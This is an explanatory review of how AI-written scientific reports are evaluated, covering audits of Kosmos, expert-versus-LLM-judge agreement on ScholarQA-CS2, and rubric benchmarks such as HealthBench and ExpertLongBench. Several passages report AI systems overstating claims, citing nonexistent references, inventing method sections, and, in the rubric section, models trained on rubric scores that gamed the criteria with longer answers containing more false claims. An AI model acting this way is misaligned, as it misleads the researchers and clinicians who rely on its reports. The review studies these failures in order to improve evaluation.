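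Redoing an analysis is slow, but it can catch mistakes that a reader of the original code might overlook. One report described a very strong negative correlation between a type of membrane fat and the molecule carnosine in mouse brains. The evaluator who reran the analysis concluded that Kosmos had mixed up the values for some of the mice. With the right values, the correlation was weak and not statistically significant.

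The rule for literature statements was fairly lenient. Evaluators could pass a statement if some parts had support and others were ambiguous, whereas Huang and colleagues withhold "supported" if any part is unresolved. But "refuted" covered literature statements that lacked support as well as false ones.

Evaluators could also answer "unsure" at first. The researchers looked into each unsure answer. If the statement was unclear or incomplete, they clarified it or supplied the missing information and asked the evaluator for a definite verdict. In describing their method, they don't say how many answers were unsure or what happened when an evaluator couldn't do the analysis.

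This procedure affects the score because the evaluator graded an improved version of the statement, while a reader of the report has only the original. It also forces a verdict when the evidence is inconclusive, as it is for metformin and the lifespan of mice, so the score hides that uncertainty.

### Why synthesis is hardest to check

An evaluator can check some statements by rerunning an analysis or looking up a paper, but has to judge a synthesis statement by how well it fits the evidence, and specialists can reasonably disagree about that.

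In one example, Kosmos compared the brain lipids of mice whose bodies had cooled with those of mice kept warm. Polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one class of membrane lipid in the cooled mice and 30.0% in the warm ones. The control group had 30.6%, which did not differ significantly from either. Kosmos concluded that the shift suggested a way of adapting to cold that "could help preserve membrane function". The evaluator doubted that so small a change would matter, noted that the controls lay in between, and added, "We just don't have enough information." The final label was "refuted". A different specialist might have accepted the statement because of the word "could", and one offered a third label would probably have chosen it.

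Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos does badly on synthesis because it confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. The evaluators also noticed that it tends to overstate its claims.

The 57.9% probably overstates how often the reasoning is sound, because evaluators were instructed to assume that the results behind each synthesis statement were correct. Suppose a statement rests on two results from data analysis, each 85.5% likely to be correct. If the errors are independent, the chance that both results are correct and the inference is reasonable is 0.855 × 0.855 × 0.579, or about 42%. This is not an estimate of how many conclusions are true, because some are true even though the argument for them fails.

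### How uncertain the percentages are

The published percentages fit only one plausible set of counts, given in the table below. From these we can work out 95% Wilson intervals, a standard way of showing the uncertainty in a percentage from a small sample. If *p* is the share supported, *n* the number of statements and *z* = 1.96, then:

- centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)
- half-width = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

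For all 102 statements, the centre is 78.3% and the half-width is 7.8 percentage points.

| Type of statement | Supported | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74–92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64–92% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36–77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71–86% |

The synthesis figure is very uncertain, with an interval from about a third to about three quarters. The evidence that synthesis is less reliable than data analysis is stronger. If the two were equally reliable, a gap this large would appear by chance only about one time in fifty.

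The 102 statements came from three reports, but the reasoning above assumes that each was drawn independently from everything Kosmos writes. Statements in the same report tend to be right or wrong together. If Kosmos mixes up the values for some mice, every correlation that uses those values may be wrong. An easy dataset could likewise make a whole report look good.

Survey statisticians handle this by calculating an effective sample size, *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*). Here *m* is the number of statements per report, about 34, and *ρ* measures how alike the statements within a report are, from 0 (no more alike than statements from different reports) to 1 (all right or all wrong together). Even small values of *ρ* make a large difference:

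| *ρ* | Effective sample | 95% interval for overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 102 | 71–86% |
| 0.05 | 38 | 64–89% |
| 0.10 | 24 | 60–91% |

The true value of *ρ* is unknown. Mitchener and colleagues break their results down by type of statement rather than by report, and three reports would be too few to estimate it well anyway. Even the wider intervals don't account for the possibility that the company picked reports that were better than usual.

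Checking more statements from the same three reports would help very little. Checking three statements from each of 34 reports would help much more, but someone would have to learn 34 datasets instead of three, and specialists would be needed in more fields. Prediction-powered inference can use machine labels to make estimates from a small expert sample more precise, but the experts still have to label a representative set of texts.

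The overall percentage also gives every statement the same weight. According to Mitchener and colleagues, each discovery in a Kosmos report comes with about 25 claims. If 24 minor claims are right and the discovery itself is wrong, the account still scores 96%. This is realistic because the discovery is usually a synthesis statement, the type on which Kosmos is least accurate. Auditors can instead choose claims by importance and risk, as Huang and colleagues did.

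### Three hypotheses in radiation biology

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) tested Kosmos's conclusions rather than a sample of its sentences. They rebuilt the analyses for three of its hypotheses about radiation biology and compared each result with a null model, which replaced Kosmos's genes with thousands of random choices from the same data. This shows what result to expect if there is nothing special about the proposed genes.

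Kosmos generated the hypothesis that cells in which certain DNA-damage genes are more active before irradiation will respond more strongly through p53, a protein that helps control how cells react to damage. Only four cell lines had complete data. The correlation across them was −0.40, opposite to the prediction, and 76% of random five-gene sets gave a correlation at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat call the hypothesis false, but "unsupported" seems fairer, because with four cell lines even a perfect correlation has a p-value of 0.083, so the usual test could not have confirmed the hypothesis.

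The next hypothesis was that the activity of two genes, OGT and CDO1, predicts how strongly breast cancer cells respond to radiation. Across 16 cell lines, OGT had a correlation of 0.23 with radiation response, and 34% of random genes did as well or better. CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70, which only 0.39% of random genes matched. Nusrat and Nusrat count CDO1 as a well-supported discovery, but they tested it on the same data that Kosmos had analysed. If Kosmos found CDO1 by searching thousands of genes for a strong correlation, we would expect CDO1 to beat nearly all random genes, and only new data could show whether the link is real.

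The last hypothesis was that the activity of 12 genes predicts whether prostate cancer will return after treatment. In 248 patients, higher scores based on these genes were associated with more recurrence. The hazard ratio, which compares the rate of recurrence at different scores, was 2.46, with a p-value of 0.007. The 12 genes also ranked patients by risk better than about 98% of random 12-gene sets. But by hazard ratio, 37% of the random sets had an effect at least as large. Many genes track how fast cells divide, which itself predicts recurrence, so a random set can also appear to predict it. Nusrat and Nusrat call this result ambiguous.

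Someone who read only the reports would have had little chance of noticing these problems. The p53 hypothesis fits textbook biology, and a p-value of 0.007 looks convincing. Even evaluators following the procedure in the Kosmos accuracy study could have missed the problem with the 12 genes. If they had rerun the analysis and got a hazard ratio of 2.46, they would have marked the statement as supported, because their instructions were to check whether the result could be reproduced, not whether random genes would perform as well.

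Three hypotheses are too few to give a success rate. The hypotheses and the 79.4% both come from the November 2025 version of Kosmos. *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, May 2026) describes a rebuilt system and calls the older one "Legacy Kosmos".

### Later audits of AI scientists

Most later audits cover AI systems that do machine-learning research, where an auditor can often open the code and result files. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, covers only this field for that reason.

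*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) is the audit closest in design to the Kosmos study. Human annotators checked 256 numerical claims from 18 AI-written papers against the files the AI systems had produced. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A program that only checked whether a number appeared somewhere in the files would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misplaced numbers. The researchers' own program also checks whether the surrounding text points to the right result. Annotators could trace 78 of the 85 numbers it certified, but it certified only 23% of all the claims. Most of the claims it left uncertified were also traceable, so treating them all as false would reject more good numbers than bad ones.

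The makers of AI scientists have also published audits, which usually show their own system ahead of its rivals. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, used automated labels to compare four systems on three research tasks. For their own system, 3.6% to 16.7% of claims conflicted with the evidence or could not be verified, depending on the task and the kind of evidence. Human reviewers, who had access to more evidence than the program had used, then checked 20 selected records and changed six labels, all to "supported". *ScientistOne* (2026) describes an audit of 75 papers in which every rival system had failures such as made-up method sections, and up to 21% of references did not exist.

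In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had volunteers review whole papers written by their system. The volunteers wrote 282 reviews, covering 140 of the system's 166 papers on AI. They thought some papers were strong, but often found narrow experiments, weak methods and research integrity problems. Two of the named reviewers were authors of the study and worked for the company that built the system.

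## ScholarQA-CS2: researchers judge whole reports inside and outside their speciality

Specialists can judge a whole report much faster than they can check its claims. They read two or three reports on the same question and say which is best. Many benchmark builders use such rankings to decide whether to trust an LLM judge. They have experts rank a sample of reports, then compare those rankings with the LLM's scores for the same reports. If the two mostly agree, they use the LLM alone to score the remaining reports.

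### OpenScholar against human writers

Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, had experts compare AI answers with human ones. OpenScholar is an AI system that searches 45 million open-access papers and writes answers with citations. Twelve PhD students and postdoctoral researchers wrote 108 questions in computer science, physics and biomedicine, and spent about 56 minutes answering each one. Sixteen experts, including these twelve, then judged the answers, but never those to their own questions. They preferred OpenScholar's answer to the human one 70% of the time when the system ran on GPT-4o, and 51% of the time when it ran on a much smaller model. They preferred GPT-4o's answer only 32% of the time when it couldn't search for papers.

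Each comparison took about five minutes. The human answers averaged 290 words and the AI answers between 280 and 720, depending on the system, so reading a typical pair would take three or four minutes. The experts also had to score both answers for organisation, coverage, relevance and usefulness, so they must have had almost no time to open the cited papers.

Length explains little of the preference. OpenScholar's GPT-4o answers were 2.4 times as long as the human ones, so the researchers had GPT-4o cut 50 of them to about 333 words. Experts rated the shortened answers as better than or equal to the human ones in 75% of cases, compared with 77% for the full-length answers.

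Asai and colleagues also had an LLM judge score the answers on the experts' five-point scales. For organisation and coverage, it gave the same score as the expert only about half the time, and the correlation between their scores was weak (0.10 to 0.34). But the judge's average scores differed from the experts' by only about 0.2 points, and both ranked the systems in the same order.

### Testing the ScholarQA-CS2 judge

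According to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), the computer science part of OpenScholar's benchmark later evolved into ScholarQA-CS2. Ai2 is the Allen Institute for AI, which helped to build both. Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025), in *AstaBench*, released the new version as part of a suite of tests for AI research agents. It has 200 questions from real users, and an LLM judge scores each report by averaging four measures:

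- Answer recall is the share of necessary points that the report covers, from a list that language models draw up beforehand.
- Answer relevance is the share of paragraphs that address the question.
- Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that at least partly support the claim they accompany.

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues at Ai2 tested whether experts agree with this judge. They hired five annotators at an average of $31 an hour. For each question, an annotator read reports by three of six AI systems and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each question took 45 to 50 minutes, so it cost about $25, or $8 per report. The time rose to 90 minutes when the annotators also judged each of the four qualities separately. At the same hourly rate, checking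 a report with 100 claims at 25 minutes per claim would cost about $1,290.

A ranking of three reports gives three pairwise comparisons, so the 200 questions gave 600. Two annotators judged each comparison and agreed on 55.0% of them. Cases where one annotator declared a tie and the other picked a winner count as disagreements.

Hwang and colleagues report that agreement rises to 82.9% if such cases get half credit. This can't be right, because even if all the remaining 45% were such cases, half credit would raise agreement to only 77.5%. They may have given full credit instead. If so, the annotators picked opposite winners in about 17% of comparisons, and most of their disagreements were about whether either report was better.

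The LLM judge agreed with the experts on 51.6% of comparisons, and on 62.4% of those where the experts agreed with each other. With other language models as the judge, agreement on all comparisons was between 51.5% and 57.1%.

### Why averages can agree when single verdicts do not

Hwang and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation. It is 1 if the experts and the judge put every pair in the same order, −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders, and around 0 if their orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.40 for the six systems' average results, but only 0.25 for single reports.

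Suppose two systems, A and B, each answer ten questions, and an expert and a judge pick the better report each time:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Wins for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | 7 |
| Judge | B | B | B | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | 7 |

Both conclude that A is better by the same margin, but they agree on only four of the ten questions, fewer than the five expected by chance. As in the FActScore study, the errors cancel out, so the judge is more useful for ranking systems than for choosing between two particular reports.

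Averaging removes errors only if they go in both directions. In the final rankings, the judge placed Elicit second of the six systems, while the experts placed it fifth. They disagreed on the order of four of the 15 pairs of systems, and three of those pairs included Elicit. Without Elicit, the correlation across systems rises from 0.40 to 0.70. The researchers suspect that converting all the reports to one format made Elicit's look worse to the experts. This is plausible, but they excluded Elicit only after seeing that it accounted for most of the disagreement.

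The comparison also covers only six systems, so about one random ordering in seven would match the experts' ranking at least as well as the judge's final ranking did.

### How much agreement to expect

An LLM judge that agrees with experts 51.6% of the time sounds poor, but the experts agreed with each other only 55.0% of the time. Other studies have found quite different figures:

- Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, collected 13,204 votes from 102 researchers, who asked scientific questions and chose between two AI answers.
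- *ResearchQA* (2025) had experts compare answers to questions drawn from survey articles.
- *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had 50 people with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI compare ten pairs of AI-written research reports, with five people judging each pair.

| Study | Two experts agree | LLM judge agrees with experts |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* | 55% | 52% |
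| Zhao and colleagues | 82% | 65% |
| *ResearchQA* | 84% | about 75% |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | 58% | 68% |

The first row gives the figure for the benchmark's usual judge, while the rows for SciArena and ResearchQA give the best of several judges. The studies also treat ties differently, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Agreement also depends heavily on which systems are compared. When Hwang and colleagues looked only at two systems of very different quality, the experts agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the judge 84% of the time. For two systems of similar quality, the figures were 55% and 43%. A benchmark builder could therefore make a judge look much better by testing it on a good system and a bad one.

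The last row of the table doesn't show that the judge is better than the experts, because a judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other just by predicting the majority view, which may be wrong. If five experts split four to one on every pair of reports, two experts will agree 60% of the time on average, while a judge that always sides with the majority will agree with an expert 80% of the time.

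### Near experts and deep experts

Most of the annotators' questions came at random from across computer science. In two smaller experiments, Hwang and colleagues matched the questions to the person. In the "near-expert" experiment, four annotators each picked five existing questions in or near their own field. In the "deep-expert" experiment, all five annotators each wrote five new questions on a topic they knew intimately, ideally from their own research. They rated the reports on all four qualities in both experiments, and the researchers compared their ratings with the judge's scores. The table shows how often the two sides agreed on which report was better, or that there was a tie:

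| Quality compared | Near experts | Deep experts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all four | 66.7% | 58.7% |
| Answer recall | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Answer relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Citation precision | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 63.3% | 53.3% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge, like a near expert, can estimate how a general researcher would assess a report but cannot reproduce the judgment of a specialist in the topic. If so, LLM judges would be least reliable on the questions for which specialists are hardest to find.

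The evidence for this is weak. The near experts made 60 comparisons and the deep experts 75. If all of these were independent, the standard error of the difference between 66.7% and 58.7% would be:

√(0.667 × 0.333 / 60 + 0.587 × 0.413 / 75) ≈ 0.083

The gap is 8.0 percentage points with a standard error of 8.3, so a gap this large could easily arise by chance. The 95% interval runs from about −8 to +24 points.

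Even this is too optimistic, because the comparisons, like the statements in the Kosmos study, are not independent. Each question has three comparisons from the same annotator, and if these had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would be about 10.5 points. There were also only five annotators, and they differed widely in what they valued. One annotator's medals most closely followed their own ratings for relevance and recall, while another gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims.

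The experiments differed in more than expertise. They used different questions, and the mathematician took part only in the second experiment. The researchers also lost access to Elicit and replaced it with another system, Falcon. Since Elicit had caused much of the disagreement with the judge, this change might have raised the deep experts' agreement with the judge and hidden part of a real gap. Having near and deep experts judge the same reports would have been more informative.

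The separate measures don't show a consistent pattern either. Agreement on citation recall fell by 10 points, but agreement on relevance rose by 11, and the other two measures barely changed.

A follow-up on relevance gives somewhat better evidence that expertise matters. The researchers showed annotators 151 cases in which the annotators had disagreed with the judge about whether a passage was relevant, along with the judge's reasoning where available. Near and deep experts both kept their own answer about 15% to 17% of the time, but near experts more often switched to the judge's answer, while deep experts more often called the disagreement subjective. This difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.004), although the test treated the 151 cases as independent and they came from only 20 reports.

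This suggests that people defer more to an LLM judge when they know less about the topic. We can't tell whether they were right to defer, because nobody knew the correct answers. To find out, researchers need claims they already know to be true or false, like those Huang and colleagues used to test their specialists.

### What the citation measures check

Zhang and colleagues point out that agreement between experts and a judge on which report they prefer does not validate the judge's citation scores. Those scores need to be tested separately.

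The ScholarQA-CS2 judge identifies the claims in a report and decides whether the cited sources support them. It relies on excerpts that the AI system supplies with its report instead of reading the papers, and it can award half credit when only a paper's title is available. For example, if the excerpt from the metformin study gave only the low-dose result, the judge could reasonably pass the claim that the drug extends lifespan in mice.

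In the main experiments, agreement between the annotators and the judge on the citation measures was only 50% to 63%, partly because they had picked different claims to check. Hwang and colleagues ran a follow-up in which 15 researchers in AI and language processing assessed the same 80 claims as the judge, using the same excerpts. The researchers agreed with the judge 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support, and 75% of the time on whether a citation supported its claim. Without Elicit's claims, which often confused them, the figures were 75% and 81%. In a similar task, the evaluators in the WikiCrow study agreed with each other on 77.5% of statements.

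In 85% of the disagreements about full support, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher had rejected. By the researchers' standard, it wrongly passed about 26% of all the claims and wrongly failed about 5%, so its citation recall would be more than 20 points too high. That might not affect a ranking if the judge were equally lenient with every system, but a reader who took the score as the share of claims with full support would be badly misled.

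### Why a preferred report need not be true

Neither the four ScholarQA-CS2 measures nor the experts' medals directly test whether a report is true. The medals show only which of three reports an expert liked best, and all three may contain the same mistake.

Experts do seem to give some weight to evidence. Zhao and colleagues found that when researchers voted on SciArena, supporting citations made an answer more likely to win, while irrelevant or contradictory ones made it less likely to win by a similar amount. They used a language model to sort the citations, so some of the labels may be wrong. By contrast, *Search Arena* (2025) found that general users of AI search tools preferred answers with more citations, and that irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones.

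*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes and found that researchers slightly preferred answers with a wider range of sources but fewer citations overall. Four LLM judges favoured a wide range of sources more strongly than the researchers did, although the judges saw only the answers and could not look up the sources.

Experts can easily prefer an answer for qualities other than its evidence. When Asai and colleagues analysed 59 of their experts' written explanations, 29% gave coverage as a reason for the preference, 23% relevance, 12% organisation and only 9% citations. The version of OpenScholar that experts preferred to the human answers 70% of the time also had slightly worse citation support in an automatic check. Its citation precision was 38%, compared with 44% for the human answers, and its recall was 37%,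 compared with 42%. The check may have been too strict with both, because it sometimes missed a citation in a neighbouring sentence.

One question was about ways to cool the motion of levitated nanoparticles. The expert who judged the answers noticed that the AI answer cited theoretical papers when introducing experimental techniques, and that some of its sources were not the most representative in the field. The expert still preferred the AI answer to the human one because it had more detail.

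## ExpertLongBench and HealthBench: experts write the marking criteria in advance

Experts write a rubric, which is a list of marking criteria, once and in advance, and an LLM judge then applies it to any number of answers. The time experts spend therefore depends on how many questions a benchmark has, not on how many systems are tested. By contrast, an expert's choice between two reports is little help in evaluating a third report from a new system.

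### What a rubric costs

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that *ResearchRubrics*, a benchmark of 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria, took more than 2,800 hours of human labour. That is about 28 hours per prompt, or a little over an hour per criterion. One person drafted each prompt and its criteria, a second revised them with the first until both were satisfied, and a third then reviewed them independently.

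At $30 an hour, 2,800 hours of expert work on rubrics would cost $84,000. Checking every claim made by ten systems in a benchmark of similar size would cost $1.25 million, and each new system would add $125,000. With rubrics, a new system adds only the cost of running the judge.

The comparison makes the rubric look slightly better than it is, because not everyone who wrote it was a specialist. Sharma and colleagues use "expert" to mean someone with a strong scientific or technical background who is good at designing tasks. These people worked only in domains they knew, but did not have to specialise in the topic of the prompt. Only 25 of the prompts are in the categories for AI and for science and engineering. Others ask for historical analysis, consumer research or creative writing.

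Nine annotators also marked 303 reports so that the researchers could test the LLM judges. The judges' macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict, was 0.72 to 0.76 when the only verdicts were "satisfied" and "not satisfied". It fell to between 0.53 and 0.57 with "partially satisfied" as a third option, though some fall is normal when there are more verdicts.

Agreement also depended on how the criteria were worded. Including short examples raised it by one to four points. Having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered agreement sharply, from 0.76 to 0.56 for one system's reports. So people probably can't save much time by writing rough criteria and having a model fill in the details.

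### One checklist item through CLEAR

*ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) spreads expert effort further by using one rubric for each type of task. It has 11 tasks in 9 domains, including law, medicine, chemistry and biology, with 1,050 samples in total. Some outputs can exceed 5,000 tokens. The rubric for summarising legal cases took more than 10 hours of expert effort, but its 26 items apply to 100 cases.

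A rubric this general can list "the remedy sought" as an item for lawsuits, but it can't state what the remedy was in each one. The benchmark therefore also needs a human-written reference answer for every sample. These can take a long time to write, since a proficient lawyer needs over 10 hours to summarise a complex case. Five of the 11 tasks reuse existing data, which avoids some of this work.

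The scoring procedure, CLEAR, compares the AI output with the reference answer one item at a time. Suppose some prisoners sue over their living conditions. The reference summary says that they asked for an injunction and attorney's fees, and the AI summary says that they asked for an injunction and damages. For "the remedy sought", CLEAR works as follows:

1. A language model extracts what the reference says about the remedy: "injunction, attorney's fees". If the reference said nothing about it, the model would enter "N/A".
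2. A language model does the same for the AI summary: "injunction, damages".
3. An LLM judge decides whether the reference entry contains everything in the AI entry. It doesn't, because of the damages, so the item fails on precision.
4. The judge decides whether the AI entry contains everything in the reference entry. It doesn't, because the fees are missing, so the item also fails on recall.

An AI summary that mentioned only the injunction would pass on precision and fail on recall. If 13 of the 26 items passed on precision and 8 passed on recall, precision would be 50%, recall 31% and the F1 score 38%.

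The reference answer allows CLEAR to catch mistakes that nobody foresaw, such as an invented claim for damages. But CLEAR misses false statements about anything that isn't on the checklist, and it can penalise a true detail that the reference leaves out.

Ruan and colleagues checked the extraction step on legal summaries and clinical notes, using people and a language model. The checklists GPT-4o extracted from the reference answers were over 90% faithful and complete. They used a cheaper model, Qwen2.5-72B, for the AI outputs, and its checklists matched GPT-4o's with an average F1 of 90.1% on four tasks.

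The evidence for the comparison step is weaker. To justify using GPT-4o as the only judge, Ruan and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of Gemini-2.0-Flash and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.89. This is very high agreement, but the two models could make the same mistakes, and it doesn't show whether a lawyer or a chemist would agree with either.

The first version of *ExpertLongBench* tested 11 models, and the best had an average F1 of 26.8%. The version presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, covers 15 models, and the best, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 33.4%. In the first version, models wrote something relevant to over 67% of the checklist items, but much of it was wrong. A judge that checked only for the expected topics would have given them far higher marks.

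ExpertLongBench is less informative about long scientific text than its name suggests, because its reference answers for tasks on molecules, proteins and materials synthesis average between 125 and 274 tokens. The tasks with outputs of several thousand tokens are in law.

### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has a separate rubric for every question and does not need a reference answer. A group of 262 physicians working across 60 countries and 26 specialities wrote the criteria for its 5,000 conversations about health. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar benchmark based on clinical practice in China, reports that HealthBench has 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation.

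Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1, decides separately whether the answer meets each one. The score is the net points earned divided by the total positive points available.

Sharma and colleagues report that this judge's agreement with physicians has a macro F1 of 0.709. Random verdicts would score about 0.5 if physicians marked half the criteria as met, so the judge is clearly useful but often differs from them. Physicians also differ from each other. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared three newer models with human graders in medicine and science and found macro F1 scores of 0.79 to 0.81. They describe this as within the range of human agreement reported for HealthBench and a similar professional benchmark.

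This agreement shows that the judge applies the criteria roughly as a physician would, but not that the criteria are right. *GAPS* (2025), which introduces a rival benchmark, objects that HealthBench's physicians wrote and weighted the criteria without a formal link to graded medical evidence. An answer marked correct might therefore differ from what the guidelines recommend.

OpenAI's later version, HealthBench Professional (2026), is closer to specialist work. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 525 tasks based on real queries from 190 physicians, with a physician-written rubric for each task. Some tasks involve finding and combining research evidence. The rubrics average 2.16 criteria per question, compared with 11.45 in the original HealthBench. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports HealthBench Professional scores adjusted for answer length, because length can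 influence an automatic judge.

### Criteria from survey articles

*ResearchQA* avoids hiring people to write criteria by using survey articles, where experts in many fields have already written down what matters. The language model GPT-4.1-mini turned sections of these articles into questions and short reference answers, then wrote criteria for each question. One criterion is that the answer should mention that a partial knee replacement preserves the anterior cruciate ligament. The model also wrote criteria from its own knowledge, merged the two lists, removed duplicates and kept the eight it ranked as most important. About 61% of the final criteria came from the surveys.

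The result is 21,400 questions and 160,000 criteria in 75 fields. At an hour per criterion, people would need about 80 person-years of full-time work to write them.

The human check was much smaller, with 31 annotators, nearly all PhD students, paid $25 an hour to judge a sample from eight fields. They thought 87% of the criteria deserved at least a sentence in an answer. But 15 worked on language processing and six on computer vision, while genetics, economics and psychology had one annotator each. The 87% figure might be quite different in the 67 fields that nobody checked.

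The annotators also marked how fully some answers covered the criteria. They gave the top mark, "completely covered", 12.3% of the time, compared with 26.0% for the LLM judge, although their average marks were close.

Coverage is a form of recall, so false statements in an answer don't lower it. It also tends to rise with length, even though longer answers have many more opportunities to be wrong. One deep research system covered 76% of the criteria with answers of about 270 words, and 85% when the researchers removed the word limit and its answers grew to about 1,430 words.

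### Full marks with a false sentence

Suppose a specialist writes this rubric for a question about whether metformin extends the lives of mice:

| Criterion | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that a low dose lengthened the lives of male mice in one study | 5 | 5 |
| Reports that a high dose shortened them | 5 | 5 |
| Explains that results from other studies conflict | 4 | 4 |
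| States that metformin extends human life | −5 | 0 |

An answer that makes the first three points and avoids the fourth scores 14 out of 14. It would score the same if it also said, "Females in the same study benefited just as much." That claim is false, because the study used only males, but no criterion mentions females. The specialist could add a criterion about females, but the next answer might be wrong about the strain of mouse, the age at which treatment began or the cause of death.

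Farrow and colleagues tested how often this happens in medicine. They took answers written by OpenAI's o3 model and had another model insert one error into each, such as a wrong dose or diagnosis. An LLM judge then scored both versions using the benchmark's rubric. In one example, a hundredfold overdose did not change the score.

A tie was the most common result on all three benchmarks. With each tie counted as half a win, the original answer had a 59.9% win rate against the altered one on HealthBench, where chance would give 50%. The rate was close to chance on HealthBench Professional, perhaps because its rubrics are short. Two other judges also produced mostly ties on HealthBench, so a weak judge is probably not the main reason for the ties.

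Twelve reviewers, mainly doctors and medical students, examined 117 pairs of answers, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80% of reviews, they thought the error could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. They were unanimous about wrong doses and thresholds, which were among the errors the rubrics missed most often. The errors were artificial, and real ones may be easier or harder to catch, but a false number in a scientific report seems as hard to anticipate as a false dose.

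### Negative criteria and a separate claim check

Defenders of rubrics can reply that rubric writers should also list what an answer must not say, and HealthBench and ResearchRubrics both deduct points for specified mistakes. But when Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify HealthBench's criteria, they found that 76.1% of the weight was for including something, and only 22.5% was for avoiding something or for correctness that the judge had to verify.

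This imbalance matters more when developers train models on rubric scores. In one medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, a trained model's answers met more of the content criteria, but LLM judges without the rubric rated them lower for factual correctness. The answers had also become longer and contained more incorrect claims. The researchers describe the link between these problems and the unbalanced criteria as a correlation, and the ratings came from models, not physicians.

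More specific criteria do help. Farrow and colleagues also used pairs of correct and false medical answers, with detailed rubrics written by a model that had access to the relevant facts. On the hardest pairs, the correct answer won 79% of the time, again counting ties as half a win. This fell to 66% when the researchers removed the criteria that checked specific facts.

They then added criteria for the types of error they had inserted into the HealthBench answers. The judge caught 90.6% of the fabricated evidence and 61.8% of the treatment errors. But the researchers already knew which errors to look for, which someone writing an ordinary rubric would not.

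The other option is to use the rubric to measure coverage and check the claims separately. Farrow and colleagues tried this with a simplified version of SAFE on 380 pairs that the rubric had scored equally. This version extracted the inserted error as a claim in 88.7% of cases and flagged 87.5% of those as unsupported, so it caught about 78% of the errors that the rubric had missed.

This is a large improvement, but the program also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of these may have been real mistakes by o3, and others false alarms. Nobody verified them independently. A claim check can catch much of what a rubric misses, but verifying the claims it flags takes clinicians' time, which the rubric was meant to save.

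### When the science changes

A rubric that is correct when experts write it can also be wrong a few years later. Suppose the specialist had written the metformin rubric soon after the first study and given five points for stating that the drug extends lifespan in mice. An answer that relied on the later meta-analysis, which found no significant association, would miss the five points that an outdated answer would earn. The LLM judge would not correct this, because its task is to apply the criterion as written.

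*ResearchQA* deals with this by giving each question the date of its source survey and telling systems to use only earlier publications. This is fair to the systems, but it tests what was known on that date. The systems often ignored the instruction, and about 30% of the sources they cited were too recent. This changed coverage by only about 1.3 percentage points on average, which suggests that new sources rarely cause an unfair penalty. That average covers 75 fields, so the effect could still be larger in the few that change quickly.

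Negative criteria can become outdated too. When Farrow and colleagues added a criterion against fabricated evidence, the judge often flagged genuine studies, especially ones published after its training data ended. A rubric aimed at the mistakes of one generation of AI systems may also miss those of the next. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work that found this problem even within a single training run, as the model learned new behaviour.

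Keeping a rubric current means paying experts again. At ten minutes per criterion, a physician would need about 8,100 hours to review HealthBench's 48,562 criteria once. *GAPS* offers a cheaper method. It uses a program to generate criteria from clinical guidelines, and the program could presumably run again whenever a guideline changes. But guidelines take time to reflect new evidence, and most questions at the edge of research have no guidelines.

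## DeepFact: specialists tested with planted errors, then asked to settle disputes

Sampled audits, medals and rubrics all depend on experts being right, but few studies test whether they are. Benchmark builders usually report inter-annotator agreement, which cannot reveal a mistake that both annotators make. In DeepFact, Huang and colleagues tested their specialists by planting claims with known verdicts among those they were checking. The specialists judged 60.8% of the planted claims correctly. The researchers then asked them to reconsider whenever an AI checker disagreed, and after three rounds their accuracy was 90.9%.

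### What went wrong in the pilot

Huang and colleagues designed this test after a pilot in which hard claims took hours to check. A report contains hundreds of claims, so they could not check them all.

Annotators were slower and less accurate even when they worked only slightly outside their speciality. Specialists in reinforcement learning for language models checked reports on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers, and specialists in retrieval checked reports on reinforcement learning. Expertise also went out of date, as when someone who had moved from retrieval to AI agents no longer knew the newest papers on retrieval.

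Annotators also had trouble sustaining attention. They concentrated well on the first several claims, but their work got worse as the session went on. Adding a second annotator did little to help, because one from a slightly different field tended to defer to the first or settle on the same superficial reading.

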